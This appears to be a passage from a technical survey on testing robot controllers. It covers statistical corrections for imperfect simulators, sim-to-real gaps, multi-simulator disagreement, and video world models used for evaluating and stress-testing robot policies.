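A simulator that is wrong in a consistent way can still help to estimate how well a controller works, provided that some real trials show how wrong it is. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a method from statistics called prediction-powered inference. The tester runs n cases both on the robot and in simulation, and a much larger number N in simulation only. If Y is the real score of a case and f its simulated score, the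 estimate is

average of f over the N simulated cases + average of (Y − f) over the n paired cases.

The second term measures how much the simulator overstates or understates the score, and adding it corrects the first term.

One test used a robot arm that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. The researchers had it handle 60 other toy kitchen objects, each from five starting positions, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The average score was 0.246 on the real robot. The same objects averaged 0.188 in simulation, and 700 further simulated objects averaged 0.174. Adding the difference between the real and simulated averages for the 60 objects to the average for the 700 gives a corrected estimate of 0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232.

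Adding simulated trials narrowed the 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Real scores had a variance of 0.104 across objects, but the difference between real and simulated scores had a variance of only 0.054, because objects that were hard in reality tended to be hard in simulation. Matching the narrower interval with real trials alone would take about 82 objects instead of 60. Badithela and colleagues put the reduction in real testing at over 25 per cent here and over 20 per cent for π0, a general-purpose model that they had trained further on seven objects. More simulation can narrow the interval only so far, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the n real trials.

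The guarantee holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, as long as the scores have known limits, such as 0 and 1, and the real and simulated cases are random draws from the same population. The experiments meet the same-population condition only approximately. The paired cases used 120 real objects, while the additional cases used a library of computer models filtered for similar categories and shapes. For π0, the paired objects averaged 0.820 in simulation and the library objects 0.772. This difference may be chance, but if the library objects are harder, it passes directly into the method's estimate, which was 0.78 compared with a real average of 0.825.

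A real trial and a simulated trial from the same position often give different results. To get good agreement between real and simulated scores, the team used the same random seed for both and averaged 20 simulated runs with slightly shifted starting positions for each real trial.

The method did not help in the case most like a safe controller, where failures are rare and the real scores leave little variation for a simulator to explain. From three easy starting positions, π0 scored 0.983 on the real robot, and its few failures were almost uncorrelated with the simulated ones (−0.05). The variance was 0.014 for the real scores and 0.029 for the differences between real and simulated scores, so adding the simulation made the estimate less precise.

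The pedestrian study can't use this method directly, because Fremont and colleagues picked their cases by hand. In 23 random draws, they would have expected fewer than one of the simulated failures. They could, however, weight the two groups of cases by how common each was in simulation. The unsafe cases made up 2 per cent, and 62.5 per cent of their track runs were unsafe. The passing cases made up 98 per cent, and one of their 15 runs was unsafe. Together these give

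0.02 × 0.625 + 0.98 × 0.067 = 0.078,

or an unsafe run about 8 per cent of the time, four times the simulated rate. That is probably too high, since the team deliberately chose three of the five passing cases next to failures. But if M3's first run had gone like the other two, the same sum would give 1.3 per cent. The whole difference rests on one near miss in a case that had passed.

Track runs improve the estimate of the overall rate most when they test cases that passed in simulation. The standard rule for dividing a fixed number of trials among groups gives each group a number proportional to its share of all cases times the standard deviation of its results. With these figures, the rule would assign 22 of the 23 runs to cases that passed in simulation and one to a case that failed.

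## Can the search find a cause that the simulator leaves out?

In case M3 the simulated car stayed almost six metres from the pedestrian, while the real car nearly hit the dummy. Perhaps the simulator lacked whatever made the real car behave differently. If so, there is a short argument that no search in that simulator would have found the danger:

1. A search chooses disturbances x and computes f(x), so it can return only runs that the simulator can produce.
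2. It reports a run as a failure only if the run violates the specification.
3. It therefore cannot report a real failure if the simulator can't produce that run or the specification permits it.

The argument is sound, however good the optimiser is. But it is about runs, and engineers usually worry about missing causes. A simulator that leaves out a cause can still produce the runs that cause would lead to, if some other disturbance has the same effect.

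### A drift that nobody modelled

The simulated drone removes a fifth of its height error at each step and fails if gusts with a standard deviation of 0.1 m leave it more than 0.7 m too high after ten steps. Suppose the real drone also drifts upwards by 0.08 m per step, because its motors are slightly stronger than the simulated ones. The real rule is then

e(t+1) = 0.8 e(t) + x(t) + 0.08.

Over ten steps the drift adds 0.08 × (1 + 0.8 + … + 0.8⁹) = 0.08 × 4.463 = 0.357 m to the average error. The gusts vary as much as before, so the standard deviation of the final error is still 0.166 m. The limit of 0.7 m is now 2.07 standard deviations above the average instead of 4.22. The real drone fails in about 1.9 per cent of runs and the simulated one in 0.0012 per cent, a ratio of about 1,600.

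Yet the simulator can produce every one of these failures, because a real run with gusts x(t) has the same heights as a simulated run with gusts x(t) + 0.08. But it assigns too low a probability to ten gusts with an upward bias, since the drift adds that bias on every real flight. Falsification ignores these probabilities and can find such runs easily, but every estimate of the failure probability relies on them and is wrong.

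More simulation would not correct the estimate. Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between a simulated and a real failure rate into the sampling error of each rate and the bias of the simulator. Extra runs reduce the sampling errors, but the bias, about 1.9 percentage points here, remains until someone changes the simulator.

The search can still lead to a useful repair. In the simulator, the most likely failure is a series of gusts that grow from 0.034 to 0.255 m. On the real drone, the gusts in the most likely failure reach only 0.125 m, or 1.25 standard deviations, because the drift does the rest. An engineer who saw the simulated failure would blame the weather, which is the wrong cause. But the same failure exposes a real weakness, the controller's slow recovery. If the engineer makes the controller remove half the error at each step, the failure probability with the drift falls from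 1.9 per cent to about 1.4 in a million. (A real drone might then overreact to errors in its height sensor, which this model also leaves out.)

The result is quite different if the tester limits the size of the gusts. Suppose the tester allows at most 0.1 m per step because wind records contain nothing stronger. The largest possible error in the simulator is then 0.1 × 4.463 = 0.446 m, and the search correctly finds no failure. A formal proof would reach the same conclusion. But the real drone's error can reach 0.18 × 4.463 = 0.803 m under the same gusts, and a steady gust of 0.077 m is enough to make it fail. No simulated run corresponds to this failure, so a Good–Turing estimate, which covers only what the simulator can generate, would miss it too.

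### When the controller was trained in the same simulator

The drone's controller did not depend on the simulator's mistake. A learned controller may, because training rewards whatever works in the simulator.

Suppose training can arrive at two gaits for a walking robot. With the first, the robot falls once in 1,000 walks, both in the simulator and in reality. The second relies on a grip that only the simulated foot has, so the robot falls once in 10,000 simulated walks and once in 50 real ones. Training favours the second gait because it scores better in the simulator. Testing that gait in the same simulator then gives a fall rate 200 times too low. An engineer who designed a gait by hand, without the simulator, would have no particular reason to choose the one that the simulator models least accurately.

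Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found this kind of dependence in robots that navigate indoors. They scanned a lab in 3D, rebuilt it in the Habitat simulator, and ran nine navigation models both in the simulator and on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The real robot stops when it touches a wall, but Habitat, with the settings from a 2019 research competition, let an agent slide along it. Some trained agents had learned to use this sliding to get around obstacles, taking shortcuts through spaces that a robot cannot enter.

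Across the nine models, the correlation between success in simulation and success in the lab was only 0.18. A run counted as a success if the agent stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal in at most 200 steps, even if it slid along a wall to get there. A search for room layouts where the agent fails would therefore have missed the layouts where sliding helped it succeed, although the real robot might get stuck there.

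After Kadian and colleagues changed a few settings in the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844. They chose the settings to raise this correlation, so it would probably be lower for new models. Even with the new settings, five of the 36 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on the real robot when scored by a measure that also rewards short paths. Finding these reversals required trials on the real robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, notes that most results for agents that write code to control robots come from simulation alone, with no paired real trials.

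Training models a little in the test simulator can make its results more realistic. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, using three simulators and a real robot arm. In one simulator, REALM, a little extra training on simulated data raised the average rank correlation between the models' simulated and real performance from 0.700 to 0.875. The models had learned from a broad mix of data, so without the extra training they might fail in the simulator because it was unfamiliar. According to the paper, too much of this training fits a model to fixed movements and hides how well it copes with change. The gain is also small, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five models changes the correlation by 0.1.

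### Pushes that stand in for missing causes

A tester can add disturbances that aren't tied to a particular cause. In their attacks on ANYmal, Shi and colleagues used a force on the body to stand for a shove or a heavy load, and a force on the feet to stand for a stumble or a slip. If a force can have the same effect as a cause the simulator leaves out, the search can find the resulting failure even if nobody thought of that cause.

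The tester still has to decide how large the stand-in may be. Suppose the drone's tester limits gusts to 0.1 m but also lets the adversary add a push of up to 0.05 m at each step. The largest error is then 0.15 × 4.463 = 0.669 m, and the drone passes. With an extra push of up to 0.06 m, the largest error is 0.714 m, and the drone fails. A one-centimetre change in a limit that the tester may have guessed changes the test result.

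Reporting the smallest extra push that causes a failure, which for this drone is 0.057 m per step, is more informative. Shi and colleagues similarly suggest that the mildest successful attack indicates how robust a controller is in the worst case. An engineer who later measures a drift of 0.08 m on the real drone can tell, without repeating the search, that it exceeds the margin.

Shi and colleagues also chose the kinds of disturbance from experience. They left out errors in the measured joint positions because modern joint sensors are very accurate, and they argue that the extreme joint torque failures used in an earlier study are uncommon in real use. Both choices seem reasonable, but they limit which missing causes the search can imitate. When the battery's voltage drops during a recovery, the motors weaken. A stronger push on the body might have much the same effect, but an error in the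 orientation reading would not.

A stand-in can also reproduce a missing cause while the robot is steady but not as it falls. Suppose the real robot receives its orientation reading 0.02 seconds late, and the simulator has no delay. If the robot is rolling at 2 radians per second, the late reading is wrong by 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees. An adversary that may add errors of up to 3 degrees can reproduce that error. At 5 radians per second, the speed at which the blind controller's robot rolled when the adversary made it fall, the delay produces an error of 5.7 degrees, which exceeds the adversary's limit.

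Raising all the limits does not solve the problem, because the search will then return failures that no real cause would produce, and retraining on those failures can make a controller too cautious.

### A second simulator

If one simulator leaves out a cause, another may include it. Several groups have tested the same system in two or more simulators, and the results often disagree.

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes an experiment on a camera system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The researchers ran the same evolutionary search in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and collected 400 scenarios from each. They called a scenario unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian the system had not detected. Then they ran each scenario in the other simulator.

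| Search ran in | Unsafe scenarios | Of these, unsafe in the other simulator | Safe scenarios | Of these, unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 | 171 | 38 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 | 164 | 0 |

Two-thirds of the failures found in PreScan, 151 cases, disappeared in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of them, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, so the simulators differed in how things moved. In the other 45, they still came close, but the system now detected the pedestrian. The only consistent finding about the causes was that the system did badly when the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more.

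Making the tests match took considerable work, including a two-month research visit, and some differences remained. For example, the pedestrian was a man in one simulator and a woman in the other. Pro-SiVIC also sent data faster than the rest of the setup could read it, and about a fifth of the messages were lost. The researchers ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. They did not compare the results with a real car, so the study cannot show which simulator was correct about the 38 scenarios that were unsafe only in Pro-SiVIC.

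Researchers have mostly used a second simulator to discard doubtful failures. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested lane-keeping neural networks in two general-purpose driving simulators, Udacity and BeamNG. They grouped similar roads, estimated each group's failure probability in each simulator, and multiplied the two probabilities, so a group counts as dangerous only if both simulators produce failures.

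The combined figure predicted failures better than either simulator alone in four of six cases. However, those failures occurred in a third simulator, a software replica of a one-sixteenth-scale car, which the team used in place of the real vehicle. Multiplying can also remove the only evidence of a cause that one simulator leaves out. If only one simulator models tyre slip, and the car always leaves the road in that simulator because of it, the product is 1 × 0 = 0.

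In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) present MultiSim, a search method that runs every candidate road in two simulators and favours roads on which both give similarly bad scores. They call a failure valid if it occurs in all three of the simulators they use, and assume that a valid failure is a true defect of the driving system. By this definition, 70 per cent of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65 per cent for the method of Biagiola and colleagues and 47 per cent for a search in a single simulator.

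These percentages measure agreement between simulators, not how often the failures occur on a real car. In one of the examples, a car on a 70-metre road with three bends stays in its lane in Udacity but leaves it in Donkey and BeamNG. Sorokin and colleagues would class that failure as simulator-specific, although two of the three simulators produced it. They also trained a classifier to predict which roads would produce disagreement, so that the search could skip them. This makes sense if the disagreement comes from a bug in a simulator, and they describe several ways it can. But if it comes from a cause that one simulator models and another leaves out, the search skips the roads that a tester should look at.

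A tester could instead take the cases where two simulators disagree and run them on the real machine. At least one simulator must be wrong in each case, so the real run is certain to expose an error. This would use up expensive track time, and it can't help with a cause that both simulators leave out. If neither models the battery, for example, both may give the same wrong result.

The three simulators in *A Practical Recipe* show how the choice of simulator can hide a weakness. The paper measures how much four kinds of change reduce each model's success, on a scale from 0 for the least harmful kind to 1 for the most harmful. The table gives the averages over the five models.

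| Kind of change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen objects | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.297 | not tested |
| Layout | 0.679 | 0.644 | 1.000 | 0.670 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.241 | 0.473 | 0.031 | 0.340 |
| Look of the scene | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.540 |

An average of 1.000 means that unseen objects were the most harmful change for all five models. SIMPLER doesn't vary objects in this way, so no search in it could find the worst weakness. VLA-Arena does, but it makes layout changes look much more harmful, so a tester who used it to decide what to repair would probably start with the wrong weakness. The real-world figures rest on five trials for each model, task and kind of change, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

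### Guarantees that assume a bounded mismatch

Another approach is to measure how wrong the model is and require the controller to tolerate errors of that size. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this for a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one. Their model is very simple. It treats each robot as a point that moves forwards and turns. The procedure has four steps:

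1. Drive the real robot to a random position, give it a random command, and record the gap between where it ends up and where the model predicted.
2. Repeat this, and keep the largest gap found.
3. Add a random error, no larger than that gap, to every step of the model.
4. Test the controller in this disturbed model, in hundreds of random scenarios.

The guarantee comes from the same reasoning as the 3/N rule. For the wheeled robot, the researchers used 600 measurements. If more than 0.5 per cent of random positions and commands had a gap larger than the largest one found, the chance that 600 measurements would include none of them would be less than 5 per cent. For the legged robot they had 100 measurements, so the 0.5 per cent becomes 3 per cent.

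Controllers that passed the test in the disturbed model then completed all 40 runs on the wheeled robot and all 10 on the legged one. Taken alone, these runs show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 7 per cent on the wheeled robot and about 26 per cent on the legged one.

The bound applies to single steps, and a test scenario lasts up to 200 steps. If 0.5 per cent of steps may exceed the bound, that allows one such step per run on average for the wheeled robot, and six for the legged one. The bound also holds only under conditions like those in which the measurements were taken. If a gap appears only on a wet floor and the lab floor was dry, the sample does not include it.

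Adding independent random errors to a simulator can underestimate the failure probability when the real error is systematic. Suppose tests in calm air find that the real drone differs from the model by 0.08 m per step. If the tester adds an independent random error of up to 0.08 m to each simulated step, the failure probability rises from 1.2 to about 6 in 100,000. The true figure is 1.9 per cent, because the real error always points the same way, while the random errors mostly cancel. An adversary that may choose any error within the same bound would choose an upward error at every step and find the failure at once. Measuring the gap on the real machine sets the limits for the adversary's search, so combining the two methods works better than using either alone.

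*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) lets the bound vary with the state and the command, so that a controller need not be equally cautious everywhere. It also accounts for randomness, which an earlier version of the method ignored. With the controller from that earlier version, the robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same start in the simulator Gazebo. The new bound covers the average next state, so an individual step can still end outside it.

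They measure the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, and assume that the simulator is close to reality, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything the simulator leaves out. They probably use a simulator partly because the method needs so many measurements. To know the average next state to within δ, with a chance of error β, it needs at least V/(δ²β) repeated runs for each state and command, where V is a bound on the variance. For the drone's gusts, with V = 0.01, an accuracy of 2 cm and 95 per cent confidence, that is 500 repeats at every sampled point, which is easy in a simulator but not on a real drone.

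### Failures that count as successes

These remedies address causes that the simulator leaves out. The search can also miss a failure that the simulator reproduces perfectly if the specification counts the run as a success.

Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a two-armed robot that either passes a cube from one arm to the other or inserts a peg into a socket. A scripted program did the task, and Bedi slightly varied the object's position, angle and friction. The robot judged its own success with a simple check based on its joint sensors. Bedi then read the object's true position from the simulator. For each task, he kept 500 runs that the robot had recorded as successes.

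| | Cube | Peg |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded successes that had really failed | 238 (47.6 per cent) | 159 (31.8 per cent) |
| Share of these that a detector found from joint movements | 97 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Share that a detector found from the final camera image | 99 per cent | 94 per cent |

Bedi left out every run that the robot itself had recorded as a failure, so the percentages in the first row are not failure rates for the task. They show how much a weak check can miss, because a search that used this check as its specification would have scored all 397 of these runs as safe.

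The joint detector's results are also too good. In one part of the cube task, the average joint movement was 0.8598 in real successes and 0.8608 in false ones. A program can detect that difference because the simulator has no sensor noise, but Bedi expects the noise of real sensors to hide it. Here the missing factor makes the safety monitor, rather than the controller, look better than it is. The study covers only two tasks, one random seed and a scripted controller, so the exact figures may not carry over to learned controllers.

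A tester can fix this kind of blind spot without changing the physics, because the simulator already tracks the cube's position. The tester could then search for runs that pass the robot's own check but leave the cube in the wrong place. But the tester must first specify where the cube should be, and nobody had written such a rule for the robot that kicks the person who pushed it. Crude general rules help a little. For example, a tester could list every contact between the robot and anything other than the ground, though most of the entries will be harmless.

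### How much of the risk lies outside?

Shi and colleagues make a good case for the search, arguing that random disturbances during training are not enough to expose a controller's subtle weaknesses. Their results support this: their adversaries made a competition-proven controller fall and found the side that retraining had left weak in a simpler one. The search by Lee and colleagues likewise found the coordination fault in ACAS X, though the fault had not been specified in advance. In all these cases, the simulator contained everything needed to produce the failure, and the system's response was the unexpected part.

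Against this view, Akella and colleagues observe that existing methods of building models often fail to capture rarer behaviour, such as corner cases and random disturbances. Zhao and colleagues add that a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable, but they call a hazard that the simulation misses catastrophic.

If those rare causes are also dangerous, they can make up most of the remaining risk. Suppose the drone has no drift, but ice forms on a propeller once in 10,000 flights, and the drone fails on half of those flights. Ice then causes 5 failures in 100,000 flights, compared with 1.2 from gusts. If the simulator leaves out ice, even a perfect search and repair would remove only the gust failures, about a fifth of the total.

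Both views can be right about the same controller at different times. Before anyone has searched, the weaknesses that the simulator models may be by far the larger problem, as they were for the blind controller, which fell in every attack. Each round of search and retraining reduces these weaknesses but not the unmodelled ones, so the unmodelled ones make up a growing share of the risk. To measure that share, someone would have to collect failures from the field and check whether the simulator could have produced each one. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues have such a record.

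Logs of ordinary flights can reveal some of the causes that the simulator leaves out. An engineer can subtract 0.8 e(t) from e(t+1) at each step, which leaves the gust plus any drift. After 25 steps the average has a standard error of 0.02 m, so a drift of 0.08 m stands out clearly, long before any drone has failed. The ice is much harder to find, since 1,000 logged flights would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including even one case.

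## Can generated scenes and recorded failures widen the search?

A search in a physics simulator can find the iced propeller only if an engineer has thought of ice and written equations for it. Robotics researchers have recently tried two other sources of test cases. One is generative models, neural networks that learn from large collections of pictures or video to produce new ones. Such a model can add a person or a laptop to a scene without anyone building either by hand. The other is the failures that real robots have already had.

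### Editing the camera's pictures

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, present RoboART, a Google DeepMind tool that predicts how much a change in the surroundings will worsen a learned controller's performance, without using a simulator or running a robot under the changed conditions. They tested it on two controllers that pick up objects with a robot arm, using one camera above the table and another on the wrist. Both controllers learned by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from rewards. The 3,000 or more demonstrations all had the same lighting and pink background.

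The prediction takes four steps:

1. An engineer describes a change in words, such as adding a person close to the table. An image-editing model, Google's Imagen 3, applies it to real pictures from the start of ordinary runs.
2. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, compares four edited versions of each picture with the instruction. It picks the best one or rejects all four.
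3. RoboART passes each remaining picture through the controller's network and records its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the picture inside the network.
4. It measures how far each embedding lies from the embeddings of normal pictures, and flags the picture as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold τ.

The distance for a picture o is

s(o) = the average of 1 − cos(φ(o), φ(oᵢ)) over the k most similar normal pictures oᵢ,

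where φ(o) is the embedding of o. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a picture that closely resembles normal ones scores near 0. For a change f, the anomaly rate α(f) and the predicted success rate R(f) are

α(f) = (number of edited pictures with s(o) > τ) / (number of edited pictures),

R(f) ≈ 1 − α(f).

The threshold τ comes from the scores of normal pictures that the controller did not train on. If there are n of these pictures and the controller normally succeeds at a rate R, τ is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)R rounded up. Both controllers succeeded in about 65 per cent of normal runs. With 100 pictures, (n + 1)R is 65.65, so τ is the 66th smallest score and 34 normal pictures score above it. If 90 of 100 edited pictures score above τ, the predicted success rate is 10 per cent.

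This calculation doesn't take into account gripping or whether a run with a flagged picture really fails. Majumdar and colleagues hypothesise that unusual pictures are linked to failure, and they tested this with more than 500 runs on the real robot. They changed twelve things, one at a time: three colours of light, three colours of table background, four added objects, a person near the table and the height of the table. They tested a plain diffusion policy, which produces movements by removing noise step by step, and a hybrid that could also pick a point in space and let a conventional planner find the path there.

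| | Hybrid controller | Plain diffusion controller |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of predicted and real success, from edited pictures | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error in the predicted success rate, from edited pictures | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, from real pictures of the changed scenes | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error, from real pictures of the changed scenes | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Majumdar and colleagues say that these errors are roughly what chance would produce with about 20 real trials per condition. That is fair for the hybrid controller, but the other controller's errors are larger than chance alone would be expected to produce. With 20 trials, a perfect prediction would miss the measured rate by at most 0.09 on average, about half of that controller's 0.19. Predictions from the real pictures were no more accurate overall than those from the edited ones, although there were only about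 20 real pictures per condition instead of 100. The image editing is therefore probably not the main source of error.

Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65 per cent to about 10 per cent, while a person standing close made almost no difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table would matter far more, though an engineer might well have guessed the opposite because the demonstrations had objects in many different places on the table. RoboART can therefore reveal a surprising response by the controller, but only to a change that somebody has listed. People chose all twelve changes, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest that a later version could start from such a list and add changes similar to the worst ones.

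They also used the predictions to decide what to repair. For each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted success (blue light, the changed table height and a blue background), they collected about an hour of new demonstrations, roughly 100, and retrained the hybrid controller. Success in those conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. It also rose by a factor of two to five under other coloured lights and backgrounds for which they had collected no new demonstrations. These gains are relative to the controller before retraining, so they don't show that choosing conditions by predicted success works better than collecting 300 demonstrations from conditions picked at random. A sevenfold gain is possible only where success started at 14 per cent or less.

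RoboART misses any cause of failure that a picture doesn't show. A can filled with sand looks like an ordinary can, so its embedding is normal and the predicted success stays at 65 per cent even if the arm drops it every time. The edited pictures also contain errors. Editing the lighting doesn't move the shadows, and the model edits each camera's picture separately, so an added object may have one shape in the overhead view and another in the wrist view.

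The study's checks are better than usual, though, because Majumdar and colleagues ran the robot in all twelve conditions, including those predicted to be harmless. They could therefore detect missed failures as well as false alarms.

### Running a controller inside a generated video

RoboART evaluates a whole run from its opening picture, whereas a video world model can generate the rest of the run. This kind of generative model is trained on recordings to predict what the cameras would see next, and it replaces a hand-built simulator. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained Google's video generator Veo 2 on recordings of robots at work. Given a starting picture and a sequence of arm positions, the model generates the views from the robot's four cameras. The controller uses these views to choose its next movements,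 from which the model generates the next pictures. Each run lasts eight seconds, and a person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

Choromanski and colleagues used generated videos to test eight versions of a vision-language-action model on five tasks with a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, versions with higher predicted success also had higher real success, but the predicted success rates were too low. A few paired real trials could correct a consistent error of this kind, as in the method of Badithela and colleagues.

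To create unfamiliar scenes, the team used an image editor to change the overhead picture and another version of Veo to generate matching views for the other three cameras. The changes were a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and a new object for the robot to handle. The team then rebuilt each scene with real objects. For the best controller, the videos correctly predicted that the toys would harm performance least, the cloth more, and the new objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, although it rests on only a few kinds of change.

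The videos also suggested that many failures with new objects happened because the arm went for the wrong one. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it went for a banana. Unseen objects also hurt performance the most in the real-robot tests in *A Practical Recipe*. However, all the versions did so badly with new objects that the videos showed little difference between them.

A video world model might reproduce causes of failure that nobody specified, because its training recordings contain cloth, liquids and people, which physics engines simulate badly. But the model is also limited by what those recordings show. A full bottle and an empty one can look identical, for example, so a model working only from the picture will tend to generate whichever outcome was more common in its recordings.

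The way a test works can exclude some causes of failure. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calculates the arm's position by adding up the movements that the controller commands, so a weak motor, a worn joint or an obstacle that stops the hand can't change the reported position. Better pictures would not fix this omission, which is like leaving the battery out of a physics simulator.

### Where the generated physics goes wrong

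In their survey *Robotic Video World Models*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that video models still generate futures that violate physics, with objects that appear, vanish or deform. In one of Choromanski and colleagues' videos, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another one. They also report that contact, especially with small objects, remains difficult to generate. That is also where robot arms tend to fail, by missing, slipping or dropping things.

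Errors also accumulate, because the model generates each picture from its own earlier ones. Jeon and colleagues therefore train their model partly on its own slightly wrong pictures. They ran eight controllers in 4,186 generated runs of 30 seconds each, starting from the opening pictures of real trials in RoboArena, a shared benchmark on real robots. GPT-4o, a language model that can read pictures, scored the runs. The controllers' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard.

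The scoring separates the controller's mistakes from the video's, which a plain success rate can't do. If an object vanishes when the gripper touches it, the run counts as a failure although the controller may have done nothing wrong. The judge instead gives 0 to 5 points:

| Points | What the video shows |
|---|---|
| 5 | The robot completes the task |
| 4 | It handles the object without finishing, or the video breaks down after contact |
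| 3 | The video breaks down at the moment of contact |
| 2 | The robot gets close to the object |
| 1 | The video breaks down during the approach |
| 0 | Anything else |

With these points, the rank correlation with the real leaderboard was 0.970, compared with 0.922 for plain success rates. The rule suits ranking but not searching for failures, because the video is most likely to break down at contact, and the rule then gives the controller partial credit without showing whether it would have dropped the object.

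The judge also scores the two halves of a run separately and keeps the higher score. It skips the second half if the first ends in success. A robot that sets a cup down and then knocks it off the table could therefore receive the top score.

In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated runs fail in the same way as real ones, which matters for finding faults. They trained a video model on 381 hours of recordings of a robot clearing a table. They ran seven controllers on the real robot and in the video model, starting each controller from the same 36 or 37 scenes in both. People who didn't know which runs were real judged whether the robot went for the correct object, lifted it, and put it in the right place. Each failed run was labelled by the first of these steps that went wrong. In all four categories, including "no failure", the model's runs matched the real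 run's label more often than runs from three earlier video models did.

The headline correlation of 0.929 between generated and real success is less impressive than it looks, because it partly reflects differences in difficulty between stages of the task. It covers 21 points, three success rates for each of the seven controllers. The real rates averaged 80 per cent for going to the correct object, 50 per cent for lifting and 23 per cent for placing. An evaluator that gave every controller these three averages would reach a correlation of 0.76 without distinguishing between controllers.

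Accuracy fell when the task changed. For the four controllers that did the task in the training recordings, putting utensils into a bin and rubbish into a trash can, the correlation was 0.984. For the three that did the reverse, it was 0.870 and the ranking errors were much larger, even though the objects, table and movements were the same. A search for unusual failures would go much further from the recordings than this.

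Tseng and colleagues detect when a video stops being reliable by using the same network to estimate the arm's movements from the generated pictures. If the estimate differs too much from the movements the controller commanded, the run stops. Without this check, the overall correlation fell from 0.929 to 0.871. In a search, though, the check could end a run just as a genuine collision begins, because a real arm that hits an obstacle doesn't move as commanded either.

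All these controllers fail often. In the study by Tseng and colleagues, the best one put 45 per cent of objects in the right place and the worst fewer than 1 per cent. This makes a video world model look more reliable than it would be for a controller that rarely fails. Suppose the model shows every real failure but also invents one in 5 per cent of the runs that would succeed. The share of generated failures that are real then depends on the controller:

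| Controller's real failure rate | Real failures in 1,000 runs | Invented failures | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 500 | 25 | 95 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 | 50 | 2 per cent |

Finding rare failures would also take a lot of computing. Jeon and colleagues' 4,186 runs took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or 86 seconds each. At that speed, the 83,000 random runs needed to make the drone fail once would take 83 days.

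Jeon and colleagues also generated scenes of places where few people could test a robot. They used an image editor to turn 175 pictures from ordinary trials into scenes in eight settings, including a mine tunnel, a nuclear facility and a spacecraft, and people kept 746 of the 1,400 possible results. The eight controllers' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could test robots before they go to such places.

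The comparison doesn't support that claim because it includes no trials in a mine or a spacecraft. If editing the scene from a lab to a spacecraft hardly changes the ranking, the edit may have changed only the background. A released cup floats in an orbiting spacecraft, but a model that learned about gripping from recordings on Earth would probably show it falling.

### Steering a generated run towards failure

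The studies so far generate runs and count the failures, but they don't search for failures as falsification and adaptive stress testing do. StressDream (Seo, Veer and colleagues, accepted at the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning) comes closer. According to *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026), it steers generated futures towards a chosen outcome, such as a failure, by optimising the initial noise.

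Most current video generators are diffusion models, so the same scene and arm movements lead to different futures when the starting noise changes. A cup may stay in the gripper in one video and slip in another. The noise serves the same purpose as the random seeds in the tests of ACAS X, but an optimiser can change it a little at a time to push a run that nearly failed closer to failure.

The method would be useful where the outcome is uncertain. If the recordings include both firm and slipping grips, the optimiser can find the slip without anyone writing a friction model. It can't find a kind of event that the model never generates, whatever the noise. If the model generates vanishing objects, the optimiser is likely to find those too, because a cup that disappears from the gripper looks much like one that the robot has dropped. SimuGuard could catch false ejections in PhysX by checking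 an object's speed, but a video contains no speeds or forces to check, so a person or another model has to judge whether the slip was plausible.

### Scenes chosen by language models

Language models could help with the step that physics simulators and video models both leave to people, which is deciding what to test. Choromanski and colleagues used one as a filter. They generated tabletop scenes, each with a request to the robot, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that also reads pictures, discard those that made poor safety tests. A scene stayed if it met three conditions:

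- It contains something that could be unsafe for the robot to handle, such as a knife or a full glass.
- Neither the picture nor the request is enough by itself to work out what is safe.
- Something is left open, such as which bottle the person means, where to put it or how to hold it, or a person is within the robot's reach.

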